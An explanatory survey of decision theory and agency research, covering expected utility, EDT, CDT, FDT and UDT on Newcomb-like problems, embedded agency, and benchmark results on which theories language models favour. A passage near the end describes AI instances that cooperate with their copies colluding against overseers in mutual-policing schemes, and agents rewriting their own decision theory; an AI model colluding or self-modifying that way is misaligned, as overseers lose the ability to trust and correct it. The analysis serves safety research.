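# Research agendas for understanding agency: decision theory, anthropics, embedded agency, goal-directedness and intent alignment

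## The question, and the standard model of an agent

An agent is a system that we can describe as choosing actions based on beliefs and goals. A person deciding which train to catch fits this description, and so does a chess program, but people disagree about what more a system needs to count as an agent. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have built theories of agents, and researchers who worry about advanced AI now draw on several of them. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should rank its options. Anthropics is the study of how to reason from one's own existence and observations. Research on embedded agency is about agents that are part of the world they act on. Research on goal-directedness is about what it takes for a system to pursue a goal, and research on intent alignment is about AI systems that try to do what the people they serve want.

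In 2021 the AI researcher Ramana Kumar gave a reason for putting these fields together. He asked whether the best explanation for how the future turns out will be that someone wanted that outcome or that selective forces favoured it. He called the first explanation "intelligence" and the second "evolution", a term he used broadly to include natural selection, competitive pressure, incentives, markets, and traps in which each party's sensible move leaves everyone worse off.

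Both explanations can be true at once, at different scales. Kumar granted this but set it aside because he wanted mutually exclusive alternatives: either someone was trying to produce the outcome, or no one was. The "someone" can be several agents, so this question is similar but not identical to whether a single power will end up in charge.

Suppose a marsh has disappeared. If a government set out to drain it, that aim explains both the result and why engineers tried a second pumping scheme when the first failed. But the marsh could also have disappeared because farmers along its edge each drained a strip to plant one more field, and those who didn't sold their land to those who did. The farmers all had aims of their own, but none was trying to get rid of the marsh. Studying their minds more closely would add little to an explanation based on crop prices and land sales.

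Kumar suggested that someone who expects the first answer might prefer to work on decision theory, anthropics, probability, epistemology, goal-directedness, embedded agency and intent alignment, which concern what agents are, how they work and how to build them. They might also prefer moral philosophy, value learning (methods by which a machine infers what people value) and approaches to advanced AI that focus on a single agent. Someone who expects the second answer might prefer economics and sociology, especially game theory, bargaining, cooperation and social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences). They might also prefer the theory of biological and cultural evolution, multi-agent approaches to AI, and governance, including efforts to improve global coordination.

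Kumar sorted alignment research the same way, using notation from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). *ARCHES* treats the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and its notation gives the number of humans first. In single/single delegation, one person, or one institution unified enough to be treated as one person, gives a task to one AI system. In multi/single delegation, many people give a task to one system. Single/multi and multi/multi delegation involve several systems. Kumar placed the cases with one AI system under "intelligence" and the cases with several under "evolution", regardless of the number of humans.

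The first explanation leads naturally to the study of agents. If outcomes follow from what capable agents try to bring about, then anyone who wants to predict or change an outcome needs to know what those agents aim at, what they believe, and how they get from there to an action. Knowing only one of these is of limited use. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with the friendly goal, the drone is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Kumar himself, however, was highly uncertain whether outcomes do follow from what agents try to do.

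### Expected utility

The usual starting point for all of this is a model that economics, statistics and AI share. In its simplest form an agent makes one choice. It has a set of actions. The world is in some state that the agent does not control, and the action and the state together lead to an outcome. The agent has a probability for each outcome given each action, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by how probable each one is:

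EU(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A rational agent, on this model, takes the action with the highest expected utility, or one of them if several tie.

The textbook section *12.2 One-Off Decisions* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) works through the case of a delivery robot that has to fetch the mail. The short route passes a flight of stairs, and the robot has a 20% chance of falling down them. The long route is slower but cuts the chance of an accident to 1%. The robot can also wear pads, which make a fall less damaging but add weight.

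| Plan | Chance of accident | Utility with accident | Utility without | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, no pads | 0.20 | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Long way, no pads | 0.01 | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |
| Short way, pads | 0.20 | 35 | 95 | 83 |
| Long way, pads | 0.01 | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |

For the first row the sum is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.6. Without pads, the short way is slightly better than the long way. If pads are available, the robot should wear them and take the short way. This advice depends on the chance of a fall on the short way, which someone has to estimate. If everything else in the table stays fixed, the pads are not worth wearing when that chance is below about 13.5%, and when it is above about 26% the robot should leave them off and go the long way. An error of seven percentage points in either direction is therefore enough to change the advice.

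Poole and Mackworth set the utility of the best outcome (short way, no pads, no accident) at 100 and of the worst (long way, no pads, accident) at 0. Any other outcome has utility u if the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and entering a lottery with a u% chance of the best outcome and the worst outcome otherwise. Falling on the short way while wearing pads has utility 35 because the robot is indifferent between that and a 35% chance of the best outcome with a 65% chance of the worst.

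This is why a ranking of outcomes is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet is worth 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter. The choice of zero point and unit is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which action has the highest expected utility.

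### From single actions to policies

Most agents observe before they act, and act more than once. Such an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, for every observation it might have. In *12.3 Sequential Decisions*, Poole and Mackworth give their own version of the umbrella problem, in which the agent sees a forecast (sunny, cloudy or rainy) but not the weather. With three forecasts and two choices for each, there are eight policies. Rain has a probability of 0.3, and the utilities are 100 for no umbrella on a dry day, 70 for an umbrella in the rain, 20 for an umbrella on a dry day and 0 for no umbrella in the rain. The best policy is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy, and its expected utility is 77. An agent that ignored the forecast would do best by always leaving the umbrella at home, which has an expected utility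 of 70, so the forecast is worth 7 units.

The forecast helps because it changes what the agent believes. A rainy forecast comes before 60% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, raises the probability of rain from 30% to 72%. At 72%, taking the umbrella is worth 56 and leaving it is worth 28.

Levine states the general case, which computer scientists call a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a hidden state. The agent receives an imperfect, noisy observation of that state and then acts. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The agent has a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict the results of its actions. Here the model consists of a distribution that links states to observations and a rule for how actions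 change states. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible hidden state.

To update its belief, the agent first applies the rule for its last action to the old belief, which gives a predicted probability for each state. It then multiplies each of these by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The utility function now applies to a whole trajectory, which is the sequence of states, observations and actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility over the trajectories that the world model predicts, so the drone with the mislabelled map can follow this procedure exactly and still set the pizza down in traffic.

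### What the model takes for granted

Poole and Mackworth state three assumptions: the agent knows which actions it can carry out, each action leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, and utilities express the agent's preferences. The model also makes five implicit assumptions, each of which has become a research problem: the effects of an action are well defined, the agent knows which observer it is, it is outside the world it acts on, it has unlimited computing power, and its goal is already specified.

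The problem with effects is that P(*o* | *a*), the probability of an outcome given an action, can be read in two ways. It can mean the probability of the outcome on learning that the agent takes the action, or the probability that the action would bring the outcome about. The two readings agree for the delivery robot, but they would differ if a caretaker had predicted last night which way the robot would go, and had put a mattress at the foot of the stairs if he expected it to go the short way. Taking the short way would then be evidence that the mattress is there, but wouldn't cause it to be there. The robot's choice should therefore make it more confident of a soft landing on the first reading, but not on the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the readings are guaranteed to agree only when, among other conditions, the agent's act is probabilistically independent of the state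 of the world. Decision theorists study which reading, if either, an agent should use when that condition fails.

Next, suppose that an identical robot stands in an identical corridor in another building, and that only one of the two corridors has stairs. Each robot may have a perfect map of both buildings and still not know which robot it is. The model can include the robot's identity as one more hidden fact, but it has no rule for assigning the probabilities. Assigning them is harder when the number of copies also depends on something unknown. Anthropics is the field that looks for such a rule.

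*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares what it calls a "dualistic" agent to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. A robot in a building has none of these advantages. Its map is stored on a computer that is part of the building, is smaller than the whole, and can break in a fall. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that once agent and environment are no longer separate, even calculating expected utility is not straightforward. Researchers on embedded agency ask what can replace the picture of an agent that acts on its world from outside.

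Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture. The umbrella problem has eight policies, but Poole and Mackworth's next example, in which an agent decides whether to check for smoke and then whether to call the fire department, has 1,024. A single yes-or-no decision based on five yes-or-no observations allows more than four billion. Good algorithms avoid listing every policy, but no agent in a world of realistic size can update exactly or search every possible trajectory. One response is the economist Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, which *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies to AI agents. On this view, a decision should be judged by the information, time and resources available when the agent made it, and the agent should be expected to find a good enough plan rather than the best one. A second,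 more fundamental difficulty is that an agent with unlimited computation can be uncertain about which world it is in, but never about what follows from what it knows. Real agents are uncertain about both, and the study of logical uncertainty deals with facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not computed.

The remaining part of the model is the goal. Normative decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it, sets aside the question of which values and preferences are appropriate, but engineers cannot. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook calls the design of machines that do the right thing the "Standard Model", and they point out that this approach presupposes a fully specified objective. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives self-driving cars as a case where nobody can supply one, since it is unclear, for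 example, whether fuel efficiency is part of the objective.

An agent can be unsure of its goal and still fit the standard model. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) explains that if the agent can never learn more about which candidate reward function is right, it can average over the candidates and behave exactly as if the average were its goal. This no longer works if the agent can learn. A human who reaches for the off switch, for example, gives the agent evidence about what it should have been doing, and an agent that had settled on the average in advance would ignore that evidence.

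Russell also defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) raises the difficulty that machines have no objectives of their own. Researchers on goal-directedness investigate whether a trained system can come to have objectives of its own, and how an observer could tell. Researchers on intent alignment ask what it would mean for such a system to try to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or group it is meant to act for.

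## How decision theories rank an agent's options

In the case of the robot and the mattress, an action was evidence of an outcome that it did not cause. Decision theorists have built one theory on what an action is evidence for and another on what it causes, and have since added others. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the formula that the theories share with a placeholder in it:

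EU(*a*) = Σₒ P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*)

The hooked arrow stands for "if I do *a*, then *o* happens". Each theory gives it a different meaning because the theories disagree about what the agent should imagine when it considers doing *a*.

### Conditioning and intervening

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should rank an option by the outcomes it would expect on learning that it takes that option. The agent supposes that it does *a*, updates everything it believes on this news, and averages the utilities:

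EDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[U | A = *a*, *x*]

Here E stands for the average, A for the action and *x* for whatever the agent has observed. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should rank an option by what it would cause:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[U | do(A = *a*), *x*]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the difference with a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable in terms of its causes and a random term. To condition on *a*, one leaves the equations alone and looks only at the cases in which the action happens to be *a*. To intervene, one deletes the equation for the action, replaces the action with *a* in the other equations, and recalculates the results. This leaves the probabilities of the action's causes unchanged.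 If the action is smoking, conditioning compares people who smoke with people who don't, while intervening compares a population in which everyone smokes with one in which no one does.

The two calculations agree when the action itself causes every correlation between it and the rest of the world. They can disagree in a Newcomb-like problem, because the agent's decision is evidence about something it does not cause.

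### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb devised the original problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box.

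An EDT agent reasons that if it takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the million is there, so the expected amount is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, the million is there only if the predictor made a mistake, so the expected amount is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box. With these prizes, it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

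A CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is already either full, with probability *p*, or empty. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever the value of *p*.

Nozick saw Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two accepted principles, maximising expected utility and preferring an option that leaves you better off whatever the state of the world. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Benford (2010) recalls that Newcomb himself would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

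### Changing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject both evidential and causal decision theory. They propose functional decision theory (FDT), which says that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who reads 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows the same. It would be odd to imagine one correctly giving a different sum while the other stayed the same. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. If both calculators are also pink, their colors are merely correlated, so imagining one green gives no reason to imagine the other green.

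In symbols, with F for the agent's decision procedure and F(*x*) for its output when it observes *x*:

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[U | do(F(*x*) = *a*)]

In Newcomb's problem, this output determines both what the agent takes and, 99% of the time, what the predictor foresaw. Taking one box is again worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one box. A CDT agent cannot reason this way because its causal map of the problem leaves out its own decision function, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out.

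The same disagreement arises without a predictor. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and an exact copy of it sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the copy's.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Agent defects | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A CDT agent defects because defecting gains it one unit whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both get 0. An EDT agent notes that its own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. If the two are certain to match, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0. If the twin is an imperfect copy that matches with probability *r*, cooperating is worth 2*r* − 1 and defecting 2 − 2*r*, so an EDT agent cooperates when *r* is above 75%.

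An FDT agent also cooperates with an exact copy, because one procedure produces both choices. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) traces the disagreement between CDT and FDT here to what counts as an intervention. Both players run policies compiled from the same source code. Changing the agent's policy could mean changing the physical result of compiling that code in one room, which leaves the copy unaffected, or changing how the code compiles everywhere, which changes the copy too. The paper calls the first kind of causation physical and the second logical.

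### The smoking lesion

EDT and FDT have given the same answers so far, but they differ in the smoking lesion problem, where most philosophers think EDT is wrong. The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000.

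Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does. An EDT agent calculates the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, 990,000 for refraining and 11,000 for smoking. It therefore refrains, although this does not protect it from cancer. A CDT agent smokes because smoking does not change its chance of cancer. An FDT agent also smokes because the lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of the agent's reasoning.

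Defenders of EDT reply that if the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, an agent can notice the desire, or "tickle", before it decides. Once the agent knows it has the desire, its choice gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so the EDT agent smokes. The philosopher Ellery Eells generalised this to an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle". Yudkowsky and Soares accept the reply for this case and recommend that philosophers drop the problem. They note that in a population of EDT agents no one would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

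The defence has a drawback, however, because it also applies to Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably bases its prediction on some feature of the agent that also influences the agent's choice. If that feature influences the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows what these are, then the choice is no longer evidence about what the opaque box contains. The EDT agent therefore takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

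Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, examines whether deliberation leads there. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had argued that it may not. In his model, the agent leans further towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential value, and as the agent becomes surer of what it will do, its choice becomes weaker evidence about the box. An undecided agent starts to lean towards one box. As it does, the probability of the million given one box and the probability given two move closer together. When the difference reaches 0.001 ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000), the two options have equal value, and the agent stops there, almost certain that it will take one box but never quite decided.

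Huttegger sees no reason for the agent to stop deliberating at that point, since its choice is still correlated with the contents of the box and it may have more to learn about itself. If the correlation keeps shrinking, the agent ends up taking both boxes. He accepts that this can fail, and that the two theories can still disagree, when the agent believes the predictor knows something about its decision-making that the agent can't discover by introspection.

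A tickle does not help an EDT agent with a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor then sends her a letter, explaining that he sent it because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. Given the letter, paying proves that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays, however well it knows itself. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

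EDT has a further difficulty with agents that know what they will do. An agent that is certain to take a $1 bill cannot condition on taking a $100 bill instead, because it gives that event a probability of zero. (Agents that can prove things about their own programs face a related difficulty, the five-and-ten problem.)

### Choosing a policy in advance

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. The agent knows the rules and trusts her. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the money.

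EDT and CDT agents both refuse. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying loses $100 and is neither a cause nor a sign of any gain. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay could expect 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, while one that would refuse could expect nothing. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should act on the policy that looked best before it made any observation:

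UDT: choose the policy *π* that maximises Σₒ P(*o* | *π*) × U(*o*)

Here P is the agent's prior, the probabilities it started with. A UDT agent picks the policy that is best under that prior and then does what the policy prescribes for what it has observed, so it hands over the $100.

An agent that chooses its policy by prior expected value can still respond to evidence, because a policy can specify a different action for each observation. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but, having tasted both kinds, knows that he prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that if this person had to maximise utility by his prior, he would order avocado. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that the policy with the highest prior value is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like. UDT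 departs from ordinary updating only when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else, as in the mugging.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a similar case without a coin. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift if it will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. EDT and CDT agents wouldn't pay once in the city, because they would have nothing to gain by it. They know this in advance, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In that version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 when it sees both boxes full. EDT and CDT agents who see the million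 take both boxes, while FDT and UDT agents take only the box with the million.

FDT combines two ideas that an agent could adopt separately: it evaluates a decision rule without first conditioning on what the agent sees, and it takes account of logical causation. MacDermott and colleagues show that FDT recommends one box when the boxes are transparent only because of the first idea. A version of CDT that evaluated rules in the same way would also take one box, without using logical causation. In the twin dilemma, FDT's recommendation depends on logical causation instead.

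An EDT agent does better in XOR blackmail if it chooses its policy before the letter arrives. A policy of paying doesn't change the chance of termites and costs $1,000 whenever there are none, so at that point refusing is the better policy.

The answers so far are as follows.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box (two with a metatickle) | Two boxes | One box |
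| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain (smoke with a tickle) | Smoke | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

UDT agrees with FDT on all of these problems except perhaps the smoking lesion, where UDT's answer depends on whether the probability of an outcome given a policy is evidential or causal.

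### Making a causal agent lose money

Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends, at least guarantees $1,000. A more damaging objection to CDT is that it can lead an agent to accept a loss it can foresee. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a CDT agent that keeps volunteering to play a game against a predictor with access to its source code, even though it loses every round.

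Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a simple game of this kind. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Since the buyer can take at most one box, at least one box must contain $3. The buyer's probabilities that each box holds the money therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one box must get a probability of 50% or more. A CDT agent values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted the purchase and left the box empty. The box is therefore worth 75 cents on average, and the agent loses an average of 25 cents a round.

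A causal theorist can reply that one of the boxes held $3 and the buyer picked the wrong one. This is less convincing than the corresponding defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer could have kept its dollar and knew that buyers tend to lose money. The seller makes money on average as long as she predicts the buyer's choice correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

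Yudkowsky and Soares give another example and credit the philosopher Arif Ahmed with similar objections. Death will come for a man tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has perfectly predicted which city he will be in. For $1 the man can buy a truly random coin. If he lets the coin choose his city, Death cannot predict where he will go, and he has a 50% chance of surviving. A CDT agent accepts that Death will be waiting wherever it decides to go. But when it compares the two cities, it treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so at least one city always appears to offer at least a 50% chance of survival. The agent therefore sees no benefit in the coin and declines to buy it.

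James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, who work on CDT, have proposed that the agent deliberate until its beliefs about its own choice stabilize. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even then, the agent places no value on the coin.

### What counts as the same procedure

The main objection to FDT is that no one has said precisely what it recommends. Its formula requires the agent to suppose, for each option, that its procedure outputs that option, and all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false. The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, observes that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box", then the supposition that it outputs "two boxes" implies that the opaque box is empty, that it is full and that it contains a round square. He also asks whether the agent should hold fixed what its procedure outputs in other problems.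 If it doesn't, it might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true. An FDT agent may have already worked out that it takes one box, and it must still consider what would happen if it took two. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a method for finding these dependencies as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

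MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It runs a different algorithm from ours if the sign means what it means to us, but the same algorithm if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers. He sees no further fact that would settle which algorithm it runs, and thinks the same holds for the predictor. He adds that a predictor may not need to run the agent's procedure at all. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, she can do better than chance by asking where people come from. On the most natural reading, an FDT agent would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes.

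MacAskill also offers a counterexample to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box, and she left a note saying so. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box anyway and dies, because the predictor almost never places a bomb when the agent's decision procedure outputs "left". MacAskill thinks that any acceptable theory must tell an agent who knows the result of each option to take the better one.

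Demski replies that the best policy depends on how agents come to be in front of the boxes. Nearly every agent disposed to go left finds no bomb and saves $100. The agent in the story is the one exception in a trillion trillion, and Demski would not judge a policy by that case alone. He also argues that UDT gives clear answers in problems with a single agent without saying what would follow from a false mathematical statement. This answers the charge of vagueness for such problems, but not for harder cases, such as twins. The disagreement about the bomb also remains, because it is over whether an agent should judge its options by what it knows now or by what it expected before it knew.

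### "Why aren't you rich?"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from the results agents get. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and agents who take both leave with $11,000. This challenges defenders of taking both boxes to explain why the agents they consider rational end up poorer.

Causal decision theorists traditionally answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could equally reward people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but no one would adopt that rule as a theory of rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes the agent will take, not about how the agent decides. They call a problem "fair" if, roughly, the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every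 fair problem they have found. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely.

MacAskill replies that the argument begs the question, because each theory's choices come out best by its own account of expected utility. Schwarz adds that which theory does best depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who see a full box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, those who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000 and those who take one leave with $1,000,000. Among agents who face a blackmailer, those who pay do better, although agents known to refuse may face fewer blackmailers.

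He also constructs a case in which FDT agents do badly by their own standards. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, so, following FDT, he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his position has no children and is happier.

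Sjölander complains that writers on both sides call one theory better without saying how they measure this. He proposes judging a theory by how well people would do on average if everyone in a population were made to follow it, for example through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is one of his own, in which each agent estimates its own utility under each possible action and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

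The choice of measure depends partly on what people want a decision theory for. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an online essay, argues that a decision theory identifies sensible decisions and has nothing to do with which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A commenter objects that this settles the argument by definition. MacAskill would treat decisions and dispositions as separate questions, since it may be right to defect on a given occasion and also right to become the kind of person who cooperates.

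### Newcomb's problem made concrete

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that what the agent should do in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. Neal thinks the debate has lasted fifty-seven years because people have not pictured the problem concretely.

With existing technology, a predictor could use statistical patterns in people's histories and measurements to predict their choices well enough to create a conflict between EDT and CDT. Neal argues that in such a case it is rational to take both boxes, as CDT recommends. But he thinks a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts, and if consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too. The participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. Her choice might therefore cause the predictor to fill the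 box, so CDT itself recommends taking one box.

Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and she cares how much the real participant gets. Taking only the opaque box then has a 50% chance of causing the million to be there and a 50% chance of giving up $1,000. The argument depends on her caring about the real participant. In discussing the bomb case, a commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that a strictly selfish simulation has no stake in the result, since it ends as soon as it has chosen.

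If Neal is right, and if MacAskill is right about what FDT implies when a predictor relies on people's nationality, then CDT and FDT agree on Newcomb's problem. Both recommend taking two boxes if the predictor uses statistics and one box if it simulates the agent. Only EDT without the metatickle defense recommends one box in both cases. CDT and FDT still disagree on the prisoner's dilemma, where Neal argues for defecting.

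### When the agent is software

Neal's participants are human, and people almost never meet exact copies of themselves or predictors that can read their minds. MacDermott and colleagues observe that AI systems differ because other agents can duplicate or inspect their source code or model weights. Two instances of the same model working on the same task may be close to the twins of the thought experiment. A developer who tests a model before deploying it is a predictor. The limit Huttegger found to his reconciliation is also likely to matter for AI systems, since someone who can examine a system's weights may know things about how it decides that the system cannot discover.

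An agent's decision theory affects safety as well as performance. Some proposals for aligning AI use several agents to police one another, hoping that each will do best by reporting the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents that cooperate with their copies could instead collude against their overseers. With the payoffs in the table above, EDT agents would collude whenever they were more than 75% likely to make the same choice. A designer who relies on such a scheme would prefer CDT agents, while one who wants AI systems to keep agreements with each other might prefer agents that cooperate with their copies.

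The designer's choice of decision theory may not last. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent that expects to face predictors has a reason to rewrite itself. In Newcomb's problem, committing before the prediction to take one box causes the predictor to fill that box. The agent would not rewrite itself to handle predictions already made, so an agent that starts with CDT and can modify itself would end up following CDT for those predictions and something closer to FDT for later ones.

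Schwarz suggests changing what the agent values instead of its decision theory. If each twin cared about the other's payoff as much as its own, each would value their total payoff, which is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does. A CDT agent would then cooperate whatever it expected its twin to do. Schwarz would choose to build this kind of agent for a world like ours. But developers don't write a decision theory into a language model directly, and researchers have begun to test which decision theory a model's choices fit.

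## Which decision theories language models favour, and what training does to them

The main test of how language models handle Newcomb-like problems is DTBench, a set of 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 of the questions test capability and have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Such a question might describe a problem and ask what CDT recommends. Random guessing would score 40%. The other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. These have no correct answers, so the benchmark records only whether each answer agrees with EDT alone, CDT alone, both or neither.

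In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores leaned more towards EDT on the attitude questions. They also compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and a model's general ability still predicted its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood that scenario. The trend therefore can't be entirely because all models lean the same way and stronger ones are better at working out which answer fits.

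The capability questions have since become too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. Models have continued to lean away from CDT. In 2026 the benchmark's developers found a correlation of about 0.8 between capability and rejecting CDT's answers across all the models they tested, with 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's.

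DTBench's questions rarely separate EDT from FDT or UDT, so an "EDT" answer mostly means an answer that CDT would not give. When models can name any theory, they tend not to name EDT. In tests for *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100.

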